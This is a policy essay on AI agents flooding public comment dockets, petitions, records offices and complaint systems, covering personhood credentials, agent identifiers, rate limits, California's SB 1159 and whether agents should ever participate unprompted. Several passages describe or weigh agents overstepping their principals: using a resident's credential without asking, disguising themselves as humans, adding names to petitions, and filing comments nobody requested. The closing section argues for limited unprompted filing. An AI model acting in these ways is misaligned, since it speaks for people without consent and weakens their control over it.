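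The bill is poorly suited to the problem Higgins describes. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), he recalls that his office's concern began before AI, with false profiles and one person using many email addresses to send the same comment. That person would pass the bill's check because they are human. The bill also has no rule against false attribution, unlike California's ban on using AI to fake a person's participation.

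One of the revisions may help people whose names have been misused. The original text let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment with a count of the rest, a practice ACUS has also suggested agencies consider. Comer's text drops that option. Posting one sample saves space, but someone searching a docket for a letter in their own name would not find it if the agency hadn't posted that copy.

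The committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on July 22, 2026 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). Legis1, a political data service, lists every vote in favour as Republican and every vote against as Democratic. The full House does not seem to have voted on the bill since, and the bill is not law.

### Proof of personhood

A forum that needs to count people has to know that 200 accounts belong to 200 different people. Proof of personhood can show this, ideally without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known design.

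A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and proves that they are a real person who has not already enrolled. The issuer puts a digital credential on their phone. When the person visits a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, along with a pseudonym that works only on that site. The site can recognise the person when they return, but it cannot learn their name or match the pseudonym to one on another site, even with the issuer's help.

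A regulator could treat each docket as a separate site and count one position per person on each docket without knowing who anyone was. Someone who wanted to comment as invented residents would have to find real people willing to lend their credentials. If each credential cost $20 to rent, the 97,500 comments in the earlier example would cost almost $2 million instead of less than $4,900.

How well the limit works depends on the issuers. If the regulator accepts credentials from three issuers that do not compare records, one person might appear three times. A credential also doesn't show that its holder lives in the district, read the comment, or is the person named on it. An agent that can unlock the resident's phone could use her credential without asking her.

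World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, already runs a system of this kind. It photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb to stop anyone from enrolling twice. Privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting the scans in 2024. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. The law behind the wallets provides for pseudonyms, though pseudonyms alone don't stop one person from using several.

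### Identifiers for agents

A forum could have agents prove which agent they are, instead of having users prove that no agent is present. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as which system it is and whether it has been involved in past incidents. A forum could use the identifier to block one misbehaving agent without blocking every agent from the same company.

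Signed web requests already let a forum check which company runs an agent, which is part of knowing whom it speaks for. The company creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them. The agent signs each request it sends to a website with the private key. The website uses the published key to check the signature, which an impostor without the private key cannot produce. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025.

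A valid signature shows the regulator that the request came from OpenAI's service, but not that the resident asked for anything, because the same key signs requests for every user. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues address this with a further credential, in which the user states what a particular agent may do for them.

For the heater fee, the resident's phone might sign a short mandate allowing her agent to file one objection to the proposal in her name before the comment period closes. The regulator would check her signature on the mandate and the agent's signature on the comment, and refuse a second comment. This would prove that she agreed to object to the proposal. To prove that she also approved the wording, her phone would have to show her the finished comment and sign it, so that any later change would invalidate the signature.

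The regulator would still need to know that the key belonged to her, and she would have to keep it out of the agent's reach, because a mandate proves nothing if the agent could have signed it. A signature from a phone that requires her fingerprint each time would be much better evidence, although she could still approve a comment without reading it.

All of this is voluntary for now, and an operator who wants an agent to pass as a person can leave out the signature. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would ban intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service, according to *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026). The bill was still in committee in late September.

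### Commenting without a name

Each of these checks can put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee of the gas company might support the heater fee, or a tenant might want to describe a landlord's dangerous wiring. Both may lawfully comment without a name, and Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments. If the site first required a confirmed email address or a government credential, they would have to trust the agency never to leak, publish or share it. Some would stay silent, and the agency would not know how many.

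Disguise can be legitimate for software too. Brown points out that journalists, security researchers and people studying discrimination use automated tools that work only if the website doesn't recognise them. This is a good argument for letting agents look at a site unannounced, but a weaker one for letting them file comments there under a person's name.

Much of the conflict goes away if the forum checks only what a comment claims about who is behind it. An anonymous comment attributes nothing to anyone, so the forum has no consent to verify. Staff can judge its argument but should not count it as the view of a separate resident. A named comment should need confirmation from the person named, since a false name may harm someone else. A petition that counts people could ask for a personhood credential instead of a name.

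This still leaves some people worse off. People without a passport, a smartphone or a fixed address may be unable to get a credential, and would then not be counted. The tenant has a different problem, because staff may need to check the facts that make the comment valuable. A private reply address would let staff ask about the wiring without learning the tenant's name. But a detailed enough answer might identify the building, and the landlord would know who lived there.

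## How much may one person's agents submit?

A regulator can confirm which person is responsible for each comment and still receive more comments than its staff can read. The usual remedy is a rate limit. Websites have long used rate limits to protect their servers, but protecting the staff who read submissions is harder.

### What a rate limit counts

A common design is the token bucket. Each user has a bucket that gains tokens at a steady rate until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the site refuses requests when the bucket is empty. Suppose a city's records office gives each account a bucket that holds three tokens and gains one every six days. A resident who has not written for a while can send three requests at once, but must then wait six days to send a fourth. Over the long run, she can average five requests a month.

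An agent can get around this limit by using more accounts. Five requests a month through 200 accounts is 1,000 requests a month, and each account looks as restrained as the resident's. The office could attach its limit to something else, but every option has a weakness:

| Limit per | How an agent gets around it | Who suffers by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens more accounts | A group that files for many members |
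| Device or internet address | Switches addresses, as Weiss's program did in 2019 | People who share a library's connection |
| Person | Borrows or rents other people's credentials | Someone with many genuine problems |
| Topic, such as one docket | Splits one subject into several | Latecomers, if the limit covers everyone's comments together |

A total limit per topic also invites sabotage, because opponents could use up the quota in the first hour. Limits per person are the most promising, but they require the office to know which accounts belong to the same person. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services, partly because software could then enforce such limits. (Ticket sellers that limit purchases per customer, and Wikipedia, which limits how fast bots edit, have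 to choose what to count too.)

Regulations.gov identified each organization allowed to file comments automatically by a code, called a key, and limited the number of requests made with each key. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *New Regulations.gov API*, a commentary on the planned filing tool, suggested that a rate limit might stop one group from sending many comments quickly and make fraud less likely. GSA set the limit at 50 requests a minute and 500 an hour. At that hourly rate, an organization could use one key to file 12,000 comments a day, or 720,000 in a 60-day comment period, which would take 60,000 hours to read at five minutes each. It could also ask for a second key.

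That limit could keep a website running, but it did little for the people reading the comments. The organization's promise that its comments came from real people protected those readers more, if it was true. When GSA disabled the tool in 2025, it kept an exception for federal agencies' approved uses, according to an email that Common Dreams quotes. The limit for everyone else is now effectively zero, but an agent that can operate a web browser can still use the ordinary form.

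### Caps on grant applications and papers

Research funders and conferences usually know who their applicants are, so they can set limits per person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, did so after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in one round. Since September 2025, NIH (2025) has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* tells researchers to keep their own count, based on NIH's review rounds rather than the calendar year.

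NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few researchers. That makes the cap easy to defend but limits how much work it can save reviewers. If 50 researchers would each have submitted 40 applications a year, the cap removes 1,700 applications. But if AI help leads 10,000 others to submit two applications a year instead of one, reviewers get 10,000 more, and those researchers are all still well under the cap.

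Something similar seems to have happened at computer science conferences. The machine-learning conference ICLR limits each author to 20 papers for its 2027 meeting. Authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one, unless a co-author is qualified to review for ICLR. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and the organizers say that even 20 is unreasonably high. They set a high limit partly to protect junior researchers, who cannot always control how many papers a senior colleague puts their name on.

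ICLR received about 60,000 submissions under these rules, three times as many as the year before, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The organizers acknowledge a loophole in the rule for newcomers. An experienced researcher can lend their name to a paper they did not work on, much as someone might rent out a personhood credential.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers for its 2027 meeting. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its committee of 99 researchers wanted few enough papers to discuss them properly, and also worried about authors who use AI to solve important problems without understanding the results. The call for papers requires every listed author to be human and allows exceptions on request.

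Even with a cap of five papers per author, the public list of STOC submissions contains 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number. The total might have been higher without the cap, but nobody can tell by how much. A limit of five still leaves plenty of room for growth, since 333 people each submitting five papers alone could have produced the whole list.

### When every request is reasonable

A limit per person can fail even if everyone obeys it. Suppose a records office serves 200,000 residents and can answer 40 requests each working day. If one resident in a hundred has an agent that files one request a week, the office receives 2,000 requests a week, or 400 each working day. After a year of 250 working days, 90,000 requests are waiting, which would take the office nine years to answer even if no more arrived.

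Each of these residents could have written one letter a week without an agent. California's SB 1159 lets people use agents if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", and one letter a week probably meets that standard.

A stricter cap could reduce the number of requests. The office can answer 10,000 requests a year, or five for each of the 2,000 residents with agents. But if every resident had an agent and used the full allowance, the cap would have to be one request every 20 years, which would be useless to someone with three urgent problems in one month. A fixed cap therefore depends on a guess about how many people will use it, and that guess will become outdated as agents spread.

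An agent can allow for this before it files anything by considering what would happen if every principal's agent did the same. Agents have less reason to dismiss that question than people, who often do so because they expect that most others won't act the same way. Thousands of people may use copies of the same model with similar instructions, and those copies are likely to make similar choices. The default behavior a developer sets applies to all of them.

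In the earlier heater example, about 97,500 comments arrive if every agent comments whenever its principal has more than 5 cents at stake. If every agent sets the threshold at $10, about 670 arrive, as many as when people wrote their own letters. The $10 threshold would limit the number of comments as the effort of writing a letter once did.

That rule would also silence most of the people affected, as the half-hour letter did. A joint comment does better on the same test, because every agent could add a name without giving the regulator more to read. So the agent should often change how it takes part instead of staying out.

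An agent's answer depends on how it describes what it is doing, so it should consider the general rule it is following, such as "file whenever this might save my user a dollar". If it instead defines its action as "objecting for a resident of this street with this wiring", it can conclude that almost nobody else would do the same.

A restrained agent may also put its principal at a disadvantage if other agents file freely. An agent would be wrong to withhold a resident's only complaint about a dangerous boiler because the office is busy. The test works better for choices that do the principal little harm, such as combining four questions into one letter, leaving out weak arguments, or waiting for a reply before writing again.

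Some offices are also slow by choice. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain administrative burdens that discourage people from applying. *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (Beckett, 2026) describes building an agent to request documents from the European Commission, which often leaves such requests unanswered for months or years. If agents held back whenever an office was slow, offices could avoid scrutiny by delaying. An agent facing a backlog should therefore avoid wasteful submissions but still exercise the rights of the person it represents.

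### Real residents and long objections

Most of the pressure on public offices seems to come from honest submissions, not fraud. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand for a government service to AI. Officials made the link in 58 of them. In most cases, ordinary people acting in good faith used a model to write the text and then submitted it themselves. The collection cannot show how common such surges are or that AI caused them, and only 25 cases include figures over time.

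The British service Objector helps people oppose planning applications. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1159, it scans an application for grounds for objection, ranks them as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters and speeches. It can also make videos to influence councillors. The couple who designed it estimated they had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans for a building near their home. Residents who cannot spare that time or pay a consultant can now do something similar in minutes. A limit per person would not stop 300 neighbors from sending one letter each, and there seems to be little reason to stop them.

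Other cases are easier to limit. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes one resident in the English Midlands who sent more than 500 objections to a single housing application, all apparently AI-written. They included an error-filled 160-page report criticizing a 35-page transport statement. Repeating an objection gives it no extra weight in the decision, but planning officers must still read and record every message. A limit of one objection per person, with a chance to correct it, would hardly have weakened this resident's case.

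Longwall also describes a resident who accidentally sent the council a whole ChatGPT conversation. The resident had received a draft about their own concerns, then asked whether there was anything else to add. ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of several developments. If every objector's agent did that, every application would attract every possible objection, and officers could not tell which problems local people had noticed. An agent could suggest further grounds to its principal, but it should include only those the principal recognizes as real concerns.

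Rate limits don't restrict the length of submissions. In Schmitz and colleagues' collection, 76 of the 84 cases involved longer or more complex submissions, while 50 involved a larger number of submissions. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long, and sending one would not break a limit on the number of letters. Longwall suggests word limits and structured questions about topics such as roads and design. Word limits work poorly if people can attach files. Regulations.gov, for example, limited each automated comment to 5,000 characters but accepted attachments.

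### Six million complaints

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies, and passes most of them to the companies for a response. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold increase by September 2026 but gives no starting date. The annual totals in CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) show growth on a similar scale:

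| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Chen attributes the increase to ordinary people who used AI to help them complain, citing Schmitz. The CFPB blames "bad actors" and says the growth coincides with language models and AI agents that help them file duplicate and spurious complaints. It also accuses credit repair companies of misusing the system. Neither gives a count of AI-written complaints. Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

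The CFPB's figures partly support both accounts. In about 82% of the complaints the agency received in 2025, a company confirmed that the person named was its customer and answered with an explanation or relief. That suggests most complaints concerned real people, though it does not show that those people wrote or authorized them. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints, or 8% of those they received, as suspected fraud. One credit reporting company made more than 90% of these returns, so the figure depends heavily on its judgment.

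Credit reporting accounted for 88% of all complaints, and companies offered non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 40% of those they handled. Many of these complaints probably had merit, although a company might sometimes change a record because that is cheaper than investigating. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* attributes the growth in early 2025 to payment scams and publicity about the dismantling of the CFPB. Scams can explain only a little of the growth, because complaints about money transfers and virtual currencies made up less than 2% of the year's total.

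In February 2026 the CFPB added pages of warnings to its complaint website, telling people to take credit report errors to the reporting company first. Experts quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* fear that the warnings will deter people with legitimate complaints, especially older people and low-income families. An agent can get through pages of legal language in seconds, so the warnings may mostly deter people who file without one.

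### Who loses under the alternatives

Governments can introduce fees quickly, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom-of-information requests. Suppose the stakes behind the records office's 400 daily requests follow the same pattern as in the heater example, averaging $2. A $4.60 fee would then deter nine in ten requests and leave the 40 that the office can answer. But whether people pay also depends on how much money they have, so poor people would lose most. The fee would not deter a rich campaign, which could file 97,500 comments for about $450,000, roughly a tenth of what the broadband industry's campaign spent in 2017. Schmitz and colleagues add that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

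A refundable deposit is fairer to honest people who can afford it. If the office keeps a $20 deposit on 2% of honest submissions by mistake and on 90% of junk, the average cost to the sender is 40 cents for an honest submission and $18 for junk. People without $20 to spare still couldn't file. Critics of the office might lose their deposits unfairly, because its own staff would decide which submissions were junk.

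The office could instead hold a lottery, answering 40 of the day's 400 requests at random. Rich and poor would have the same chance, but someone facing eviction would have no better chance than someone who was merely curious. An agent could also raise its principal's chance of an answer from 10% to about 65% by entering ten copies of a request, so the office would still need a reliable limit per person.

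A random sample of public comments can measure opinion, but it is likely to miss arguments that few commenters make. A sample of 1,000 from the 97,500 agent-written comments would show the balance of opinion among commenters to within about three percentage points, but it would have a 99% chance of missing the only comment about old wiring. A US agency that read only the sample would also risk breaking its duty to consider relevant comments.

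Merging duplicates avoids most of these losses when many people make the same point, but it may overlook people whose comments look routine and contain one important difference. It also does little for individual cases, since 400 people with errors in their credit reports need 400 corrections.

STOC tries to bring back some of the effort that AI removes. Its *Author Video Instructions* require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes for every paper, with a human author presenting and visible on screen. A paper without a video by the deadline counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch, so the rule takes more time from authors than from reviewers. A public office could similarly ask for a short phone call, but this would disadvantage people who find it hard to speak, or to call during working hours.

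The remaining option is to use AI to process what arrives. In 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, which was more common than adding fees or other obstacles. If AI did 90% of the work on each request, the staff who once answered 40 a day could answer 400. They would fall behind again if the share of residents with agents rose from 1% to 2%. People with unusual cases that the software misreads are the most likely to lose out. Staff would have to spend some of the time saved checking its decisions and hearing appeals, so the office could answer fewer than 400 requests a day.

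## Should an agent ever comment, petition or vote on its own account?

Rate limits manage submissions that people want to make. But if a resident's bill-paying agent objects to a heater fee unprompted, even one comment may be too many, because no person decided to send it. An abstention norm would keep agents out of civic processes unless a person sends them. The case for this norm is strong for votes and petitions but weaker for comments, because a regulator who asks for comments is partly asking for information.

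### The argument for staying out

The argument runs as follows:

1. Civic processes give influence to the members of a political community.
2. People are members because the community's decisions bind them and because they answer to others for their part in it.
3. Present AI agents are neither bound nor answerable.
4. A self-directed submission therefore takes influence from people who are.

Political philosophers still argue about who should have a say in a decision. Bowman, in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, asks whether it should be the people the decision affects or the people subject to the resulting rules. A worker abroad who makes gas heaters is affected by the fee but not subject to it. The resident's agent is neither affected nor subject, because it won't pay the fee or go without heat, and no court can fine it if its comment contains a lie.

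The claim that civic processes belong to members is too broad, at least for US dockets. Federal law allows "interested persons" to comment, whether or not they are citizens. For example, Embratel, a Brazilian company, submitted a partly AI-written filing to an FCC docket. Foreigners are allowed to comment because they might know something useful, and an agent could too.

Whether an agent could be an interested person is unsettled. ACUS warned in 2021 that computer-generated comments might raise a legal problem on this point. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reported a year later that nobody had found such comments to violate federal law. Both date from a time when the obvious concern was a person running a script, rather than software deciding on its own to comment.

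Corporations are a harder test because they have no feelings and no vote, yet they file many of the most detailed comments. But they can be held accountable, since a court can fine a company and its contracts still bind it after the managers leave. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that corporations, churches and unions can maintain a coherent self-image, so that others know what to expect of them. An agent can maintain a persona too, but its operator can replace the model at any time, and the new model is not bound by what the old one wrote.

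So a participant doesn't have to be human. An agent with money to lose, a lasting record and someone obliged to answer questions about it would be much closer to a corporation than today's agents are.

Children show that being answerable isn't necessary for having a voice. The law binds a six-year-old, who is plainly a member of the community but can answer for very little and cannot vote. Yet the UK Parliament's petitions site sets no minimum age for signing. Being unable to answer for much may still be a reason to delay the vote. The argument for abstention survives if we split its second step into two requirements. A voice requires a stake in the outcome, and a formal share of power also requires answering for how one uses it. The resident's agent has no stake of its own, so it qualifies for neither a voice nor a formal share of power.

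The answer could be different for future agents. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, whose makers do not even let her form political opinions. The paper concludes that excluding her from politics would plausibly wrong her, because rational agents like her have a strong interest in having a say over arrangements that affect them. Lebrun's *The Artificial Voter* considers the conditions under which an AI could legitimately vote. Neither case resembles a program that pays heating bills, but both are reasons to limit the argument against agents participating on their own account to present agents.

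If someone made 1,000 copies of Emma on the eve of an election, it wouldn't be obvious whether she should have one vote, 1,000 or none. Giving each copy a vote would let whoever owned the most computers choose the government. So even if a society owed Emma a say, it would have to decide how to count her copies before letting her vote.

### What an extra voice takes from the others

The argument's last step is easiest to defend for votes. If 1,000 people vote and an agent adds one vote, each person's share falls from 1/1,000 to 1/1,001, and if the people are tied, the agent decides the result. The agent can't make up for this by contributing what it knows, because a ballot records only a choice and not the reasons for it.

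A docket works differently, because one person's good argument does not take away from another's. Staff need perhaps five minutes to read a correct point about wiring, and it may improve the rule for everyone. ACUS, quoting the Supreme Court, describes comments as a chance for an agency to "avoid errors and make a more informed decision", so the agency has an interest in hearing a good argument from any source.

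ACUS's advice reflects this interest. It suggested that when an agency relies on a comment it knows is computer-generated, the agency should say so in the final rule, which implies that such comments can be useful. Under this approach, staff can use a comment's argument without counting its source as another opponent of the fee.

That interest covers a new argument but not 10,000 copies of it. A board member who counts messages could also mistake an unlabeled objection from the resident's agent for a message from another angry voter.

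### California's SB 1159, clause by clause

California has gone further than most places in writing a version of this argument into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026, and it became Chapter 863 of that year's statutes. The official text, which GovBuddy reproduces, has four operative provisions.

Under seven state laws, AI systems, autonomous agents and robots do not count as a "person", a "member of the public" or any similar term. Together, these laws cover public records (including the Legislature's), meetings of state and local bodies, state regulations, administrative hearings, environmental reviews and coastal planning.

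This removes any claim to be heard that an agent might have had, but it doesn't forbid the agent to write or an official to read the message. If the resident's agent points out a mistake in the heater proposal, the air district may fix it or delete the message.

The drafting is a little careless about corporations. The public records clause also excludes "other nonhuman entities", just after a line stating that "person" includes corporations, which are not human. The findings refer to "legally recognized entities", so a court would almost certainly still count companies as persons. A company whose only business was running an agent would presumably count too, and the agent could comment in the company's name.

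A separate rule bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before an agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. This rule applies to governmental agencies generally, not only under the seven laws.

The law covers less fraud than it seems to, because it defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A simple script that swaps synonyms arguably cannot do that, so the student who sent the FCC 7.7 million comments under invented names in 2017 might fall outside this rule. A campaign worker who typed in strangers' names by hand would also fall outside it. Other laws on fraud or impersonation may cover both cases, but it is odd for the legality of inventing a resident to depend on the software used.

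The law does not prohibit people from using AI or agents, including as assistive technology, for their own dealings with government if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

Suppose a reporter has an agent send a records request to each of California's more than 480 cities to learn how they buy police drones. Few residents ever do that, but reporters did it by hand long before AI. The reporter has gone too far if "ordinary" means typical of the whole public, but 480 requests may be fine if it means typical of reporters.

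The law also leaves unclear what happens to someone who exceeds the ordinary volume. The clause is an exception to a ban, but the sections containing it ban nothing and only define who is a person. A city might argue that it doesn't have to answer the extra requests because they come from an AI. The reporter would reply that she is a person whatever tool she uses. Her argument seems stronger, since the law excludes AI systems from the definition of a person but doesn't exclude people who use them. No court has yet ruled on the question.

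Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. A separate law, SB 1000, sets out what these tools must do. Each tool checks images, video and sound but not writing, and only for its own developer's AI system (SB 1000, text published by CalMatters, 2026).

A detection tool might help with a fake speaker at an online meeting, which was one of the sponsor's worries. But it takes only uploaded files or links, so a clerk would have to record the speaker and check the recording afterward, perhaps with a different tool for each developer. Finding no hidden mark would prove little, because some marks can be removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, conceding that compressing a file can defeat some of them. Finding a mark could also mislead, since a resident who cannot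 speak might use a synthetic voice to express her own views.

SB 1159 has no urgency clause and specifies no starting date, so it takes effect on California's default date, January 1, 2027. It sets no fine, creates no right to sue and names no enforcer. The official digest also marks it as imposing no new program on local governments, a label that bills creating crimes do not usually get. A prosecutor might try using the state's Unfair Competition Law against a campaign business, as lawyers have suggested for the 2019 bot law, but that would not work against a lone hobbyist.

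### Why the Legislature passed it, and who objected

Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, cited the CiviClick emails and complained that "AI slop drowns out the voices of genuine human citizens". At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he said the bill would protect agencies and, more importantly, Californians' right to petition their government. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records floor votes of 38–0 in the Senate and 74–0 in the Assembly, then 37–0 when the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes.

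The main example is a poor fit for the law. If CiviClick did not use AI, as it says, the ban on faking people with AI would not have applied even to letters whose supposed senders knew nothing about them.

The findings give two reasons to exclude AI agents. The first is that agents could file millions of requests and comments, use up staff time and drown out residents. The second is that public participation presupposes consciousness, moral agency and judgment, which AI systems lack. The first reason justifies limits on volume, but it is a weak reason to exclude a single useful comment. The second would exclude that comment too, but it would also exclude corporations, which the law still allows to participate.

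According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, Senator Cabaldon also argued from patent law, citing a federal appeals court's ruling that only natural persons can be named as inventors and patent office guidance that compares AI to laboratory equipment. The comparison supports letting residents use agents, as inventors use equipment. It gives less support to excluding AI on principle, because the court was interpreting the word "individual" in the Patent Act, not deciding who deserves a say in government.

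In its analysis, the Assembly privacy committee doubted that the definition would do much, noting that no government agency treated AI systems as people anyway, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". At the committee's suggestion, Cabaldon added the protection for people's own use of AI and the ban on faking a person. The ban, added in June, is probably the most useful part of the law.

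Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition had objected to the version before those changes. Oakland Privacy shared the worry about how officials would tell people from AI. It also argued that the records law already lets agencies ask for a narrower request when one is too burdensome, and that city clerks have long coped with regulars who speak on every item. The First Amendment Coalition worried for researchers who send the same request to many agencies.

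The changes address part of this, since researchers may now clearly use AI to write a request, but they don't address the complaint about officials. The final law sets no standard of proof for deciding that a comment came from an AI, and it gives no way to appeal to anyone a clerk mistakes for a bot. It would be safer to answer any request that a person could reasonably have made, and to ask who is behind it only when the volume becomes a problem.

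### How much of a civic act a person can hand over

SB 1159 treats every kind of engagement alike. The acts themselves differ a good deal in how much of them an agent can do:

| Act | What gives it value | What a person can hand over | Could an agent do it unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a fact | It is true, and others can check it | Finding, writing and sending it | Occasionally, with a label |
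| Stating a principal's view | The principal holds it | Wording and sending, once she has taken a position | No |
| Signing a petition | Someone chose to endorse this text | Filling in the form, once she has seen the text and agreed | No |
| Giving testimony | The witness has first-hand knowledge and can answer questions | Preparation, translation, reading a statement aloud | No |
| Voting | An eligible voter made a free and secret choice | Research, advice, help with marking the ballot | No |

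Submitting facts is the easiest task to delegate to an agent because a fact's value does not depend on who submits it. If a proposal misquotes a figure from a survey, anyone can check the survey. But a claim about someone's view, such as "this resident opposes the fee," is false unless the resident opposes it.

An agent can't truthfully sign a petition for itself on the UK Parliament's site, because signers must declare that they are British citizens or UK residents. Each person can sign a petition only once and must then click a link in an email. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000.

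Suppose 60,000 people have signed a petition against a heater fee, and a popular household agent adds the names of 40,000 owners who have never heard of the petition. The petition reaches the threshold for a debate, but the added signatures mostly reflect how many people bought the agent.

The European Citizens' Initiative has stricter checks, but they would still miss this. It lets EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law. An initiative needs a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. Signers must be old enough to vote in European elections, or 16 where a country allows it. National authorities verify the signatures, sometimes by checking a random sample. If household agents had added 20,000 of 100,000 signatures in one country, using their owners' correct details, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. All 200 would match real,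 eligible citizens in the population register, so a check that is good at catching invented people would not show whether the owners had agreed to sign.

Another reason for people to give their own testimony is that an agent knows only what they have told it. It can read out the resident's account of her wiring, but if a board member asks whether the electrician had warned her about the fuse box and she hasn't told the agent, it would have to stop and ask her or fabricate evidence by guessing.

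*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that agents who know their users' preferences could attend public deliberations that those users lack the capacity to handle themselves, though it expresses reservations about replacing human participation entirely. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) prefer using AI to make it easier for people to take part in discussion, and argue against substituting a machine's judgment for human choice. The two views overlap, since both are compatible with an agent that attends a planning meeting, reports what happened to a resident and asks her what she thinks.

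The disagreement matters most for voting. Voters can change their minds when they have to decide, and an agent that votes on their predicted preferences takes away that chance to reconsider. If a vote only records a preference, though, an agent that predicted preferences accurately enough could cast it, and people could vote on hundreds of laws a year instead of choosing a representative.

Existing law lets people delegate their votes, but only to other people. A British voter can appoint a proxy, who must be eligible to vote in that election and may act for no more than four people, at most two of them living in the UK. The cap prevents anyone from collecting a large block of votes, as a single AI model could do by serving millions of voters.

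Even an honest and accurate model would be dangerous at that scale. Suppose 10 million people each vote wrongly by mistake 2% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely to favor either side. About 200,000 votes are wrong, but the errors nearly cancel out, typically moving the margin by about 900 votes. If all 10 million use one model that misreads 2% of them in the same direction, the margin moves by 400,000. Voters could not easily catch the error, because a secret ballot leaves them no proof of how their agent voted. A receipt could give them that proof, but they could then show it to someone paying for their vote.

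### An error that nobody asked about

An abstention norm is hardest to defend when the agent could plainly help. Suppose the resident's agent reads the heater proposal while checking her bills. The regulator estimates that new wiring costs $300 a home, but the public survey it cites gives $3,000. With 20,000 homes needing new wiring, the true cost is $60 million, not $6 million. The comment period is open, and the resident has given the agent no instructions about commenting.

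An agent's silence about an error does little harm if someone else is likely to notice it. An industry's lawyers will probably notice an error in a national rule, but perhaps nobody will notice one in a local rule that attracts a handful of comments, and the board will vote on a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten. Protecting the residents' influence would be a strange reason for the agent to stay silent, since the error will hurt those same residents.

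Telling the resident is usually better. The agent can put two sentences in its next message to her, with links to the proposal and the survey. If she sends the correction or asks the agent to send it, a person has decided to speak and can answer for it. She may also know something the agent doesn't, for example that the district corrected the figure last week.

Leaving the decision to her also reduces duplicate reports. If 10,000 household agents found the same mistake and filed directly, staff would need about 833 hours to read the reports at five minutes each. If the agents told their owners and 2% of them wrote in, it would take about 17 hours. But the mistake could go unreported if every owner assumes that someone else will write.

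Some principals would rather leave the error alone. A company that sells electric heaters might be glad that the cost of wiring looks low and tell its agent to drop the matter. The agent should then stay quiet, as an employee usually would about an argument a rival had missed, but it should not put the $300 figure in the company's comment. If it found the mistake only by comparing the estimate with the company's private invoices, it has even more reason not to go to the regulator.

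The agent's remaining option is to file a labeled comment saying that it is an AI, that nobody asked it to comment, that it takes no position on the fee, and that the proposal and the survey give different figures. Staff could check the discrepancy in a minute. From January, a California agency will have no duty to an AI commenter, but it can still use the correction, and ACUS's advice gives federal agencies a way to acknowledge such corrections.

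Accurate reports can still bias the process. An agent whose job is to keep bills down will look harder for errors that make the fee seem cheap than for errors that make it seem expensive. If thousands of such agents filed only what they found, every report might be accurate, yet the corrections would push the rule in one direction. Agents might also raise false alarms, which staff would have to check too.

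An agent therefore seems justified in filing without instructions only if the error is serious, the evidence is public and the principal cannot be reached in time. A misplaced decimal point in a gas pressure limit might qualify. Even then, the docket may be the wrong place to report it. Federal proposals name an official to contact with questions, and a short, labeled note to that person is much harder to mistake for public opposition than a docket comment.

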